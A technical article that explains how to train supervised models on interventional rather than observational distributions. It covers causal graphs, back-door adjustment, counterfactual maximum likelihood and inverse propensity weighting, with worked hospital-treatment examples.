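# Training supervised models on interventional rather than observational distributions

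## Causal models, interventions and confounded training data

Supervised learning usually treats the training data as a fair sample of the cases the model will see later. But doctors choose which patients to operate on and photographers choose what to put in the frame, and a model trained on the resulting data also learns the associations those choices created. Methods that train on an interventional distribution are meant to remove such associations. The practitioner writes down a causal description of how the data arose, changes the part that produces the unwanted association, and fits the model to the data that the changed process would have generated. Nobody has collected those data, so the practitioner has to estimate the loss on them from the existing data.

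Image captioning provides a simple example. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks* that a captioning model with ordinary training is very likely to write "toilet" for any bathroom, even one without a toilet, because most photographs of bathrooms contain one. They offer this as an illustration and don't report how often it happens, but the general failure is well documented. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions they tested, depending on the model, mentioned an object that was not in the picture, and that the word "kitchen" often came before an imaginary sink. Newer models also make this kind of error. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one object of a common pair from real photographs, and the open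 model Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 48.0% of their deliberately leading questions about the erased object.

A bathroom has tiles, a bathtub and a toilet because someone fitted out the room to be a bathroom. The tiles and bathtub do not cause the toilet to be there, and removing the toilet later leaves the tiles in place. Causal models represent these relationships exactly.

### Structural causal models and the do-operation

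A structural causal model lists the variables in a problem and states how each one gets its value. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, lightly adapted, every variable V has an assignment

V := f(PA, U)

where PA stands for the direct causes of V (its "parents"), U is random noise from outside the model, and f is a fixed function. The sign := marks a one-way relation. An ordinary equation can be solved for any of its terms, but an assignment cannot: pushing a book harder changes where it ends up on the desk, and moving the book does not change how hard anyone pushed it. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the list into a graph. If the graph has no cycles, one can generate data from the model by drawing the noise and then computing the variables in order, causes before effects. The distribution of data generated in this way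 is the observational distribution, and the training data are a sample from it.

The intervention do(T = t) replaces the function that normally determines T with the constant t and leaves every other assignment unchanged. In the graph, this deletes all arrows into T, since T no longer depends on any other variable, but keeps the arrows out of T. The distribution over the variables in the changed model is called the interventional distribution. An intervention can also set T by a random draw that doesn't depend on the other variables, in which case the changed model describes a randomised trial.

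*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. You can learn a good deal about the pressure in the boiler by reading the gauge, but nothing by forcing the needle to zero, because the needle doesn't affect the boiler.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even when neither affects the other. In the bathroom photographs, the confounder is the kind of room. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw a version of this graph for vision-language models, with the co-occurrence of objects as a common cause of the image and the model's answer. No dataset records that variable, and they intervene by inserting unlikely objects into the images. Much of what follows covers the easier case in which the data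 include the confounder.

Data alone do not determine the causal graph. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and three graphs could explain such a correlation: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else (presumably national wealth) causes both. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that all three can produce exactly the same distribution over the two variables. Choosing between them therefore requires outside knowledge, and every method for training on an interventional distribution depends on that choice.

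### Observing a treatment and assigning one

An example with three variables, used by Wang and colleagues, is enough to show what an intervention does to a prediction. Let X be a patient's age, T the treatment (drug or surgery) and Y recovery. Age and treatment both affect recovery (X → Y and T → Y). Age also affects treatment (X → T), because doctors in this example tend to operate on young patients and give drugs to old ones.

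Among patients who happened to receive treatment t, the probability of outcome y is

p(y | t) = Σₓ p(x | t) p(y | t, x)

If the hospital gave treatment t to everyone, the probability would be

p(y | do(t)) = Σₓ p(x) p(y | t, x)

The second line is the back-door formula, and using it is called back-door adjustment. Both lines contain the same factor p(y | t, x), the chance of recovery for a patient of a given age under a given treatment. They differ only in that the first weights each age by its frequency among patients who got the treatment, and the second by its frequency in the whole population. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) expresses this difference as the ratio p(t | x) / p(t), since p(x | t) = p(x) p(t | x) / p(t) by Bayes' rule. The observational formula therefore gives extra weight to the ages at which doctors favoured the treatment.

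To see how much the two can differ, suppose half the patients are young, 80% of the young and 20% of the old have surgery, and the rest take the drug.

| Treatment | Recovery, young | Recovery, old | Recovery among those who received it | Recovery if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 80% | 40% | 72% | 60% |
| Drug | 90% | 50% | 58% | 70% |

The drug works better than surgery for both young and old patients, but surgery looks better by 14 points in the raw records because surgery patients were mostly young, and the young recover more often whatever the treatment. Weighting each age group by its share of the whole population puts the drug ahead by 10 points. A confounder can also hide an effect. Cho constructs a linear model in which one variable raises another while a shared cause pushes them in opposite directions, leaving their correlation close to zero.

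The name "back-door" refers to paths in the graph that run from T to Y but start with an arrow *into* T, such as T ← X → Y. The formula is valid for any set of recorded variables that blocks every such path and contains nothing that T affects, directly or indirectly. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the fatality rate among confirmed cases was lower in Italy than in China in every age group but higher overall, the same reversal as in the table. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen argue that one should *not* adjust for age when estimating the total effect of country, because on a plausible graph country influences patients' age, which in turn affects fatality, so age fails the second condition. In a well-known study of kidney stones, stone size is a confounder and does need adjustment, but one cannot distinguish the two cases by arithmetic alone.

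### Strong ignorability, overlap and propensity

The back-door formula calculates the outcome of an intervention from observational data. It relies on two assumptions, together called strong ignorability.

To state them, imagine for each patient one outcome per possible treatment, where Yₜ is the outcome that would follow do(T = t). The records contain only one of these, the one for the treatment that the patient actually had. With m possible treatments, strong ignorability requires that

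(Y₁, …, Yₘ) ⊥ T | X and 0 < p(t | x) < 1 for every t and x

where ⊥ means "is independent of". From this follows p(Yₜ = y | x) = p(y | x, t). In words, the patients of a given kind who had surgery are a fair guide to how all patients of that kind would do with surgery.

The first half is ignorability, the claim that X contains every confounder. For the hospital, it would mean that among patients with the same recorded data, the choice between drug and surgery has nothing to do with how well they would fare under either. Treatment would be as good as random within each age group, though not necessarily with equal odds. The claim fails if a surgeon notices that a patient is frail, chooses the drug for that reason, and records only the patient's age. More records of the same kind would not expose the problem, because they would also lack both the frailty and the outcome under the other treatment.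 Wang and colleagues concede that their own field has a similar problem, since annotators have habits that affect the labels they give, and datasets do not usually record who annotated what.

Overlap, the second half, requires that every treatment have some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient. If the hospital never operates on anyone over 85, the records contain no data on how often 88-year-olds recover after surgery, and that term in the back-door formula is undefined. Overlap also fails under strict rules, such as operating exactly when a risk score passes a threshold. Even if the score is the only confounder and is recorded for every patient, no two patients with the same score ever received different treatments.

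Adding more information to X makes it more believable that no confounder is missing, but it also makes overlap less likely to hold, because it divides the patients into finer groups and eventually a group contains only one treatment. When the inputs are images or sentences, almost every x occurs only once, with one t, so nobody can check overlap by counting, and any estimate has to use data from other inputs that the model treats as similar.

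The quantity p(t | x) is the propensity. For 70-year-olds, the propensity for surgery is the fraction whom the hospital operates on. In the table's example, it is 0.8 for the young and 0.2 for the old. The propensity is useful mainly because it compresses X. When there are two treatments, patients with the same propensity have the same mix of recorded characteristics whichever treatment they got, so one number can replace a long medical history. However, the propensity has to be estimated, which adds error, and it cannot correct for a confounder that X leaves out.

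### What maximum likelihood fits

Most deep networks for classification and text generation learn by maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the model q to minimise the average of −log q(y | v) over the training pairs, where v is whatever the model takes as input. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what actually occurred. With enough data the average approaches an expectation under the observational distribution p, and that expectation splits into two parts:

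E[−log q(y | v)] = H(Y | V) + E[KL(p(· | v) ‖ q(· | v))]

The first part, the conditional entropy, measures how unpredictable the output remains once the input is known, and no model can reduce it. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true conditional distribution and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Maximum likelihood can therefore at best recover p(y | v), the conditional distribution in the data as collected. Cho stresses that many different causal processes can produce the same conditional distribution, in which case the loss cannot distinguish between them.

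The same formula explains the imaginary toilet. Adding a feature w to the model's inputs V reduces the lowest loss it can reach by the conditional mutual information I(Y; W | V), which is positive whenever w provides information about y that V does not. This holds whether w causes y, y causes w, or a third variable causes both. In a photograph where a shower curtain hides half of what may be a toilet, the tiles are evidence about what the human caption will mention. As long as that association holds throughout the training data, a model that ignored the tiles would have a higher training loss.

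Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, work through a medical version in closed form. People with bad headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. A model trained to predict duration from dose will therefore predict longer headaches at higher doses, even if aspirin has no effect. In their simulated data, where aspirin does help, duration rises with dose across the whole population but falls with dose among people whose headaches were initially about equally severe.

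The aspirin forecast is correct for people who choose their own dose, and becomes harmful only when somebody reads it as advice. Chocolate consumption likewise remains a good predictor of Nobel prizes as long as nobody intervenes to change it. The guarantees of statistical learning assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. When they do, discarding an informative association can only raise the lowest attainable loss. If the distribution changes, the guarantees no longer apply, and a vision system may fail to recognise a cow because the cow is on a beach. Cho leaves open whether a predictive model should drop every non-causal association or only the unstable ones. Dropping only the unstable ones seems more sensible for a captioning model, but it requires knowing in advance which associations will stop holding.

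### From causal models to deep learning

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the structural causal model and the do-notation their present form, building on older work with linear equations in genetics and economics. The outcomes Yₜ come from a separate tradition in statistics, which Jerzy Neyman began for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin extended to data without randomisation. The two formalisms agree here, because Yₜ is Y under do(T = t). Researchers disagree about whether either is necessary. Pearl holds that statistics needs the extra vocabulary, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has called the causal wrapping a complication. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't fully side with either. They write one ordinary probability model that covers both the observed world and the altered one, and obtain the effect of aspirin without any do-notation, but keep the notation as a useful shorthand.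 Their derivation relies on the assumption that p(x) and p(y | t, x) stay the same when the rule for choosing t changes, which has to be made whatever notation is used.

Machine learning researchers took up these ideas partly through work on predicting individual treatment effects, which means estimating how much better a particular patient would do with one treatment than with another. Uri Shalit, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag published an influential method for two treatments in 2017. Wang and colleagues adapted this method to deep supervised learning, replacing patients with sentences or images and allowing any number of conditions instead of two treatments. They called the result counterfactual maximum likelihood estimation (CMLE), which is maximum likelihood on the interventional distribution.

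CMLE uses "counterfactual" in a weaker sense than Pearl does. Suppose Y := 3T + U, where U has a standard normal distribution, and we observe T = 2 and Y = 6.5. To find what Y would have been in this case had T been 1, Pearl's method first infers from the observation that U = 0.5, which gives Y = 3.5 exactly. The intervention do(T = 1) instead applies to a fresh case where U is unknown, so it gives a normal distribution centred on 3. CMLE's counterfactual examples are interventional in this way. They are outcomes drawn from p(Yₜ | x) for a condition that the input did not receive, without taking into account the outcome it did have.

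## The interventional training objective and why the data hide it

CMLE starts from the graph of the hospital example, X → Y ← T, with the extra arrow X → T through which age influences the choice of treatment. Wang and colleagues delete the extra arrow and leave the rest alone. T then has no cause left in the graph, so they draw it uniformly from the m conditions, as a randomised trial with equal arms would. The two distributions differ in one factor:

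observational: p(x) p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

interventional: p(x) (1/m) p(y | x, t)

Maximum likelihood on the interventional distribution means minimising the interventional risk, which is the model's average loss under that distribution.

### Factual and counterfactual loss

Let L(x, t) be the model's expected loss for input x under condition t, that is, the average of −log q(y | x, t) over the outcomes that would follow do(T = t) for inputs like x. The interventional risk is then

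R = E[(1/m) Σₜ L(X, t)]

This scores the model on every input under every condition, although the training set contains each input's outcome under only one. To separate what the data contain from what they lack, Wang and colleagues divide the inputs, for each t, into those that received t and those that did not:

factual loss: F(t) = E[L(X, t) | T = t]

counterfactual loss: C(t) = E[L(X, t) | T ≠ t]

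The average of L(X, t) over all inputs is a mixture of these two, so

R = (1/m) Σₜ [p(T = t) F(t) + p(T ≠ t) C(t)]

Wang and colleagues drop the factor 1/m here, which rescales the risk but doesn't change which model minimises it. Ordinary maximum likelihood minimises the observational risk, Σₜ p(T = t) F(t), which has no counterfactual terms.

We can estimate p(T = t) from the training data by counting, and F(t) by averaging the model's loss over the records with condition t. The data also include the inputs that C(t) averages over, but their recorded outcomes followed other conditions, so their outcomes under t are missing. The probabilities p(T ≠ t) sum to m − 1 over the m conditions, so counterfactual losses carry (m − 1)/m of the total weight, which is half for two conditions and two thirds for three.

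Now take a hospital with a stronger preference than the one in the earlier table. Half its patients are young and half old, 90% of the young get surgery, and 90% of the old get the drug. Suppose a model of recovery has learned the common pairings of age and treatment well and the rare ones badly:

| Patients | Share of the records | Share if treatment were random | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
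| Young, surgery | 45% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Young, drug | 5% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Old, surgery | 5% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Old, drug | 45% | 25% | 0.2 |

The observational risk is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. The factual loss for surgery is also 0.28, because nine in ten surgery patients are young. The counterfactual loss for surgery is an average over the patients who got the drug, nine in ten of whom are old, so it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.92. By symmetry, the drug has the same two losses. Each treatment goes to half the patients, so the interventional risk is (0.28 + 0.92)/2 = 0.60. A hospital that tested the model on held-out records would not notice the problem, because those records come from the same doctors and would again give about 0.28.

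### Predicting the outcome and predicting the condition

Wang and colleagues apply the objective to two kinds of task. In conditional generation, the model produces Y from X and T, such as a caption from an image and an instruction about what kind of caption to write. In relation prediction, it infers T from X and Y. In natural language inference, for example, X is a premise, Y is a hypothesis, and T is a label indicating whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The change of distribution affects the two kinds of task quite differently.

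When the model predicts Y, the factor p(y | x, t) is the same under both distributions, so a model that reproduces it exactly minimises both risks. With overlap, unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, ordinary maximum likelihood would therefore find the same function as CMLE. The intervention only changes how much an error in each group of patients counts towards the risk, which matters when the model cannot fit every group exactly.

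One reason it might not is a shortage of data. Out of 1,000 patients at this hospital, about 50 are old and had surgery. Statisticians call the situation covariate shift: the distribution of the inputs changes (here, of the pairs of x and t), but the dependence of the outcome on them does not. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that ordinary maximum likelihood is then already as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Their result applies to parametric models that are well specified, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the true conditional distribution. Up to a logarithmic factor, the excess risk shrinks like

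Tr(I_target · I_source⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of records and the Fisher information I measures how precisely data from a distribution determine the parameters. For a model with one free recovery rate per group in the table, the trace is the sum of the ratios of the third column to the second, about 11.1. In a randomised trial it would be 4, so the hospital needs almost three times as many records as a trial for the same accuracy. Weighting the records doesn't help this model. If every old surgery patient counts five times, their average recovery rate stays where it was.

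A model that is too simple also has to make errors somewhere, and weighting does help in this case. For example, a model that receives the treatment but not the patient's age has only one recovery rate per treatment, which must average over young and old patients. With the recovery rates in the earlier table, this model predicts a higher recovery rate for surgery when fitted to the records, but for the drug when fitted to the interventional distribution. Ge and colleagues prove that weighted maximum likelihood is the optimal method for certain worst cases of this sort, if the weights are bounded.

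Experiments are needed to show how much CMLE improves on ordinary training when a deep network predicts Y. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified, in which case CMLE would improve little on ordinary training. The theorem does not quite support that conclusion, because its main version assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, and deep networks violate that assumption. Ge and colleagues also cite a class of nonparametric models for which unweighted training is provably suboptimal.

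When the model predicts T, the correct answer itself changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient had surgery are

p(surgery | x, y) / p(drug | x, y) = [p(surgery | x) / p(drug | x)] × [p(y | x, surgery) / p(y | x, drug)]

The first ratio describes the doctors' habits, and the second describes the evidence the outcome gives about the treatment. Suppose recovery is equally likely under both treatments. The second ratio is then 1, and a recovered young patient had surgery with probability 0.9, only because the doctors operate on 90% of the young. Under the interventional distribution the first ratio is also 1, so the probability is 0.5. With the recovery rates of the earlier table (80% for the young after surgery, 90% after the drug), the probability is 0.89 under the observational distribution and 0.47 under the interventional one, on opposite sides of one half. Ordinary training on more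 records would bring the model's estimate closer to 0.89.

The observational answer is better for guessing which treatment a past patient at this hospital received. The interventional answer is better for someone who wants the prediction to depend on what the outcome reveals, or who expects other doctors with different habits. Improving one answer can make the other worse. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reports this trade-off in training on a mixture of observational and interventional samples. Giving the interventional samples their own batches raised accuracy on interventional data, but for one of the predicted variables it lowered accuracy on observational data, where the model had previously benefited from a spurious association.

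The choice to draw T uniformly, rather than with other fixed probabilities, also matters more when predicting T, because it changes the answer and not only the weights on the errors, as it does when predicting Y. If the intervention assigned surgery to 5% of patients regardless of age, the probability of 0.5 above would become 0.05. *Mechanism Learning* (2024) notes that keeping the observed frequencies avoids an additional shift between the old data and the new, but that a uniform distribution may be preferable when some classes are rare.

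### In what sense the risk is hidden

Wang and colleagues describe the interventional distribution as generally "hidden from the observational data", which is too strong under their own assumptions. Given strong ignorability, the hospital can estimate all four losses in the table from its records and average them with equal weights to get 0.60. It can get the same number by weighting each record by 1/(m p(t | x)), here 0.56 for the common pairings and 5 for the rare ones. The interventional risk is then identified, meaning the observational distribution and the assumptions together determine its value.

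Estimating that value may still be very hard. In the example, a tenth of the records carry half the weight. If the doctors followed their preferences 99% of the time, about ten records in a thousand would carry half the weight, and a few unusual patients could determine which model looks best. When X is a sentence or an image, the practitioner also needs a second model to estimate p(t | x), and its estimates are least reliable for small probabilities, where errors affect the weights most. It is hard to tell whether a condition had probability 0.01 or 0.001 for a particular image, but the weight differs by a factor of ten. Wang and colleagues allow X to be text or an image and assume overlap without measuring it. They avoid propensity weights by minimising upper bounds on the risk, one based on the distance between differently treated inputs and the other on generated outcomes.

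A model may be given the information that identifies an effect and still not use it. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four pretrained forecasting models that accept a planned future path for a control variable, such as a price schedule. Users compare the forecasts for two plans and read the difference as the effect of switching. Bai generated some series in which a common cause drove both the control and the outcome, and others in which the control was random. The confounding gap is the difference between a model's estimates of the same effect on the two kinds of series, and it should be zero. A least-squares forecaster closed the gap once it received the past and future values of the common cause. Given the same information, the four pretrained models had gaps 58% to 107% as large as when they had less information.

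To check that the models could have done better, Bai built pairs of causal processes with identical observational distributions but different effects. When the available information distinguished the two effects, least squares recovered the whole difference between them, Chronos-2 recovered 75%, and TiRex-2 recovered 34%. Linear classifiers using these two models' internal representations identified whether the control had been random with 94% to 96% accuracy. The models therefore represented this information but did not use it enough in their forecasts. Further training on 3,000 synthetic series with interventions reduced the gap by up to 83%. This is a single-author preprint about time series, and most of its tests use simulated data, but it gives a reason to change the training distribution even when every confounder is available as an input.

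An unrecorded confounder hides the interventional risk more completely. Suppose surgeons operated on only a tenth of the old patients, chosen for a fitness that nobody recorded, and 80% of those patients recovered. The records put no limit on how many of the others would have recovered with surgery, so if the hospital operated on every old patient, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) states that, in general, observational and interventional distributions can differ by any amount, even for small interventions. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, describes the causal assumptions that connect the two as unfalsifiable.

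*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) proves a version of this result for image generators. A sequence of models can pass the same fixed set of checks against real data and still produce different distributions of images under an intervention. The paper's practical response is to train several candidates, keep those that pass the checks, and treat their disagreement as part of the answer.

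### Which arrow to remove

Papers that train on interventional distributions differ in which causal arrow they remove and in what X and Y stand for. Wang and colleagues remove the arrow into the condition, while Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, remove the arrow into the label. Little and Badawy used images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6 in which brightness was a common cause of the label and the pixels, so a classifier could do well by measuring brightness. A random forest reached 96% accuracy on new images with the same confounding but 58%, close to guessing, on images without it. After they resampled the training images to imitate an experiment that sets the label independently of brightness, accuracy on the unconfounded images exceeded 90%.

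They target p(pixels | do(label)) by weighting each image by the inverse of p(label | brightness). With the label as T, brightness as X and the pixels as Y, this is the CMLE distribution for predicting T. The main difference is that CMLE's classifier also receives X as an input, while the digit classifier receives only the pixels. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) targets the same kind of distribution and warns that observational data do not always identify it.

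Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, also break the link between a label and an unwanted variable, which they call the nuisance. In photographs of cows and penguins, the nuisance is the background, and in their "nuisance-randomized distribution" either animal is equally likely to appear on grass or snow. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) defines a similar "unconfounded distribution". But Puli and colleagues show that a model with the lowest possible loss on the randomised data can still fail on other distributions. Suppose the label is a number y, the nuisance z is roughly a·y, and one of the features is y + z plus noise. In the randomised case, a = 0, the feature rises with the label, so a model trained on that data will use it. With a = −2, the feature falls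 as the label rises, and the model can do worse than one that ignores the features. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues restrict the model to representations of the input for which the nuisance gives no further information about the label once the representation is known. In their example, a second feature equals y − z plus noise, and adding the two features cancels the nuisance.

The CMLE classifier for T escapes this failure because it receives the confounder as an input, so X has nothing left to add. Applying the calculation of Puli and colleagues to it gives a useful guarantee. If the doctors follow some new rule for choosing t from x, the expected log-probability that the ideal interventional classifier gives to the true condition is

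log(1/m) + E[KL(p(y | X, T) ‖ (1/m) Σₛ p(y | X, s))]

The second term is never negative, so this classifier does at least as well as uniform guessing under any rule. The observational classifier can do worse. In the example with equal recovery rates, it gives one treatment probability 0.9, so its average loss in a randomised trial would be 1.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

Work on images often removes the causal arrow into the input instead. *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020) treats the network's pre-trained knowledge as a confounder of the image features and the label, and uses back-door adjustment to estimate P(label | do(image)). *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) applies the same adjustment to medical scans. Both papers assume that the confounder can be divided into recorded groups. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) could not do this because the pre-training data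 were no longer accessible, so it uses front-door adjustment, which works through an intermediate variable between the image and the caption.

Whether this cut makes sense depends on which way the causation runs. An annotator captions a photograph by looking at it, so changing the image changes the caption. But when someone decides to write a 6 and then writes it, the label comes first. Repainting the pixels afterwards doesn't change which digit the writer meant, so P(label | do(image)) is just the overall frequency of the label, which is useless for classification. For such data, the intervention should cut the arrow into the label instead.

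### The minimax argument

There is also a more general argument for preferring a causal model when the test distribution is uncertain. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, consider a user who wants the lowest worst-case error over a set of possible interventions. A model that achieves it is called minimax. Write V for the predictors and H for an unrecorded confounder, and let the outcome follow

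Y := f(V) + ξ

where ξ has mean zero and depends on H and on independent noise. The function f is the causal function, and interventions on V leave both f and the distribution of ξ unchanged. If the user predicts with some other function g, the mean squared error under an intervention is

E[(f(V) − g(V))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(V) − g(V))]

For g = f, the first and last terms vanish, so the causal function has error E[ξ²] under every intervention. Suppose at least one intervention in the set removes the confounding by making V independent of H. Under that intervention, the last term is zero for every g, so no function can have an error below E[ξ²]. Every function therefore has a worst-case error of at least E[ξ²], and the causal function attains this bound.

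A small linear example shows that using the causal slope can reduce accuracy on the training distribution. Let H and ε be independent with variance 1, and let V := H + ε and Y := V + H. The causal slope is 1, but least squares on the training distribution gives 1.5, because V also carries information about H. On that distribution, the causal slope has a mean squared error of 1 and the fitted slope has 0.5. If an intervention draws V independently of H, with the same variance as before, the causal slope's error stays at 1 and the fitted slope's rises to 1.5.

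The argument fails if none of the interventions removes the confounding. Suppose they only add a constant c to V, so that H still influences it. The fitted slope then has an error of 0.5 + 0.25c², which is below 1 when c is between about -1.4 and 1.4. The confounded model is therefore better for a user who expects small shifts. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between the causal function and any function with a lower worst-case error is at most four times the variance of ξ. They also warn that the advantage depends on having the right set of interventions. At c = 3, for example, the fitted slope has an error of 2.75. In linear models with shifts of unlimited size, the causal function is again the unique minimax solution.

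The user also has to be able to find f. If the noise in the linear case just described is normally distributed, a causal slope of 1.5 with no confounding would produce exactly the same training data, so the data do not identify the function that the minimax argument supports. CMLE avoids this problem by assuming that X contains every confounder. But then the causal function for predicting Y is p(y | x, t), which ordinary maximum likelihood also estimates. The minimax argument also gives no particular reason to draw T uniformly in this case.

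The test cases must meet two further conditions. First, the interventions must produce values of V that occurred in training, or the user must know how f continues beyond the observed range, for example that it is linear there. This is the overlap problem again. Second, the interventions must not change the mechanism for Y. If surgeons adopt a better technique, p(y | x, t) changes, and a model of the old recovery rates will be wrong no matter how its training data were weighted.

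## Reweighting and adjustment when the confounders are recorded

If a hospital has recorded every confounder, it has two ways to correct for how its doctors choose treatments. Weighting counts rare pairings of patient and treatment more heavily. Adjustment models the outcome for each kind of patient and averages the predictions over the whole population. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data and exact models, but they fail in different ways when X is a text or an image.

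### Inverse propensity weighting

The interventional distribution has 1/m where the observational one has p(t | x), so the correction is to multiply each record's loss by the ratio of the two. Write ℓ for the loss on one record. Then

E[ℓ / (m p(T | X))] = Σₓ p(x) Σₜ p(t | x) · L(x, t) / (m p(t | x)) = Σₓ p(x) (1/m) Σₜ L(x, t) = R

The propensity cancels, leaving the interventional risk. This calculation uses both parts of strong ignorability. Ignorability makes the average loss among records with a given x and t equal to L(x, t), and overlap ensures that the propensity in the denominator is never zero.

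In the hospital where doctors follow their preference 90% of the time, the weights are 0.56 and 5, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 1.0, which is exactly 0.60 with unrounded weights.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because a few records carry much of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 36% of the records. If every patient has the same chance q of getting the treatment the doctors prefer, the fraction is 4q(1 − q), so it falls to 4% when doctors follow their preference 99% of the time. With 1,000 records and exactly the losses in the table, the standard error is 0.046 if the hospital divides the weighted total by the number of records, but 0.021 if it divides by the sum of the weights. Only the second agrees with the 36% figure. A randomised trial of the same size would give a standard error of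 0.013.

Overlap alone does not control this noise. Suppose the propensity for surgery varied evenly between 0 and 1 across patients. Any patient could then have received either treatment, yet the average squared weight would be infinite, because the integral of 1/p diverges at zero. *Stable Probability Weighting* (Karapakula, 2023) reviews results showing that without strong overlap (propensities that stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1), the weighted estimate may converge unusually slowly, and its errors may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, which would make standard confidence intervals unreliable.

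A common remedy is to cap the largest weights or drop patients whose treatment was nearly certain. This changes what is being estimated, since the average no longer covers the whole population. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) does something similar inside a deep model of patients' histories. Its weights shrink the contribution of cases with extreme propensities, which the paper describes as learning on a new synthetic population. This is reasonable if users mostly care about patients whose treatment was in doubt, but it suits a hospital poorly if it wants to know what surgery would do for 88-year-olds, because they would get very little weight.

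### When the weights are estimates

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows its propensities. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and how much a poor estimate matters depends on the task. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives error bounds for training with estimated weights, including when the weights were fitted on separate data. It also notes that small errors in the weights have only a higher-order effect on the risk if the model class contains the true answer. But when a model predicts Y from X and T, this is also the case where weights are least needed, because ordinary training already finds p(y | x, t).

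Errors in the estimated propensity matter more when the model predicts T, because the weight then depends on the label itself. In the earlier example with equal recovery rates, the correct interventional probability of surgery for a recovered young patient was 0.5. If the hospital estimates young patients' propensity for surgery as 0.85 instead of 0.9, the weighted classifier learns 0.61. More records won't correct this unless they also improve the propensity estimate.

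Dhawan, Paruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects*, tested weighting where the propensities are especially hard to estimate. Their treatments were 10,000 Amazon product reviews, each appearing once in the data. The confounder was the product's number of ratings, with eight possible values, and the outcome was whether a reader bought the product. A language model, GPT-5.1, supplied the purchase probabilities, so the correct answers were known. The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model to predict, for reviews it had not seen, the average outcome if everyone read that review.

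With inverse propensity weights, the correlation between predicted and true averages was 0.190, even though training penalized weights that failed to balance the confounder's mean across treatments. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the low correlation to extreme propensities in the huge space of possible texts, which made training unstable. When they instead learned the ratio p(t)/p(t | x) directly, again balancing the mean, the correlation rose to 0.824. Balancing the mean square as well raised it to 0.874. On a synthetic dataset with simpler discrete treatments, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, 0.901 against 0.996.

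Full balance would give the confounder the same weighted distribution under each treatment as in the whole population, which is more than the task requires. If the expected outcome is a polynomial in the confounder, with coefficients cₖ(t), then

estimated average − true average = Σₖ cₖ(t) εₖ(t)

where εₖ(t) is the remaining imbalance in the average of Xᵏ under treatment t. For an outcome that depends on the confounder quadratically, the weights only have to average to one and reproduce the mean and mean square of X. They can be wrong in every other respect. In the review data, an exact guarantee would have required balance up to the seventh power, but balancing two was enough for the result above.

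Dhawan and colleagues also tried adjustment. They trained a model to predict the outcome from the review and the confounder, averaged its predictions over the confounder, and trained a second model to reproduce that average from the review alone. The resulting correlation was 0.812, far higher than with inverse propensity weights and slightly lower than with directly learned weights. Because the experiment has a single recorded confounder and simulated purchases, ignorability holds by construction. The results are good evidence that inverse propensity weights are unstable, but they don't test the effect of missing confounders.

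### Weights for other causal graphs

Inverse propensity weighting applies to graphs in which the recorded variables block every back-door path. *Learning Causal Effects via Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Jung, Tian and Bareinboim, 2020) extends weighting to every graph from which the causal effect is identifiable, including some with unrecorded confounders.

In one of their examples, doctors treating HIV choose a drug, R, based partly on a patient's disease history, X. The drug affects the patient's count of CD4 immune cells, T, which affects disease progression, Y. One unrecorded factor influences both the history and the cell count, and another influences both the history and the progression. The researcher wants to estimate the effect of the cell count on progression.

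No set of recorded variables satisfies the back-door conditions in this graph. If the researcher adjusts for neither the history nor the drug, an open path runs from the cell count back through the drug and the history to the second hidden factor, and from there to progression. But comparing patients with the same history makes the two hidden factors correlated, since one can compensate for the other in producing that history. Comparing patients on the same drug also correlates them, but more weakly, because the drug reflects the history.

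Weighting each record by p(r)/p(r | x) solves this by making the drug independent of the history, as if a trial had assigned it at random. An ordinary regression of progression on cell count and drug in the weighted data then gives p(y | do(t)). Jung and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds such weights automatically, and prove that it succeeds exactly when the effect is identifiable.

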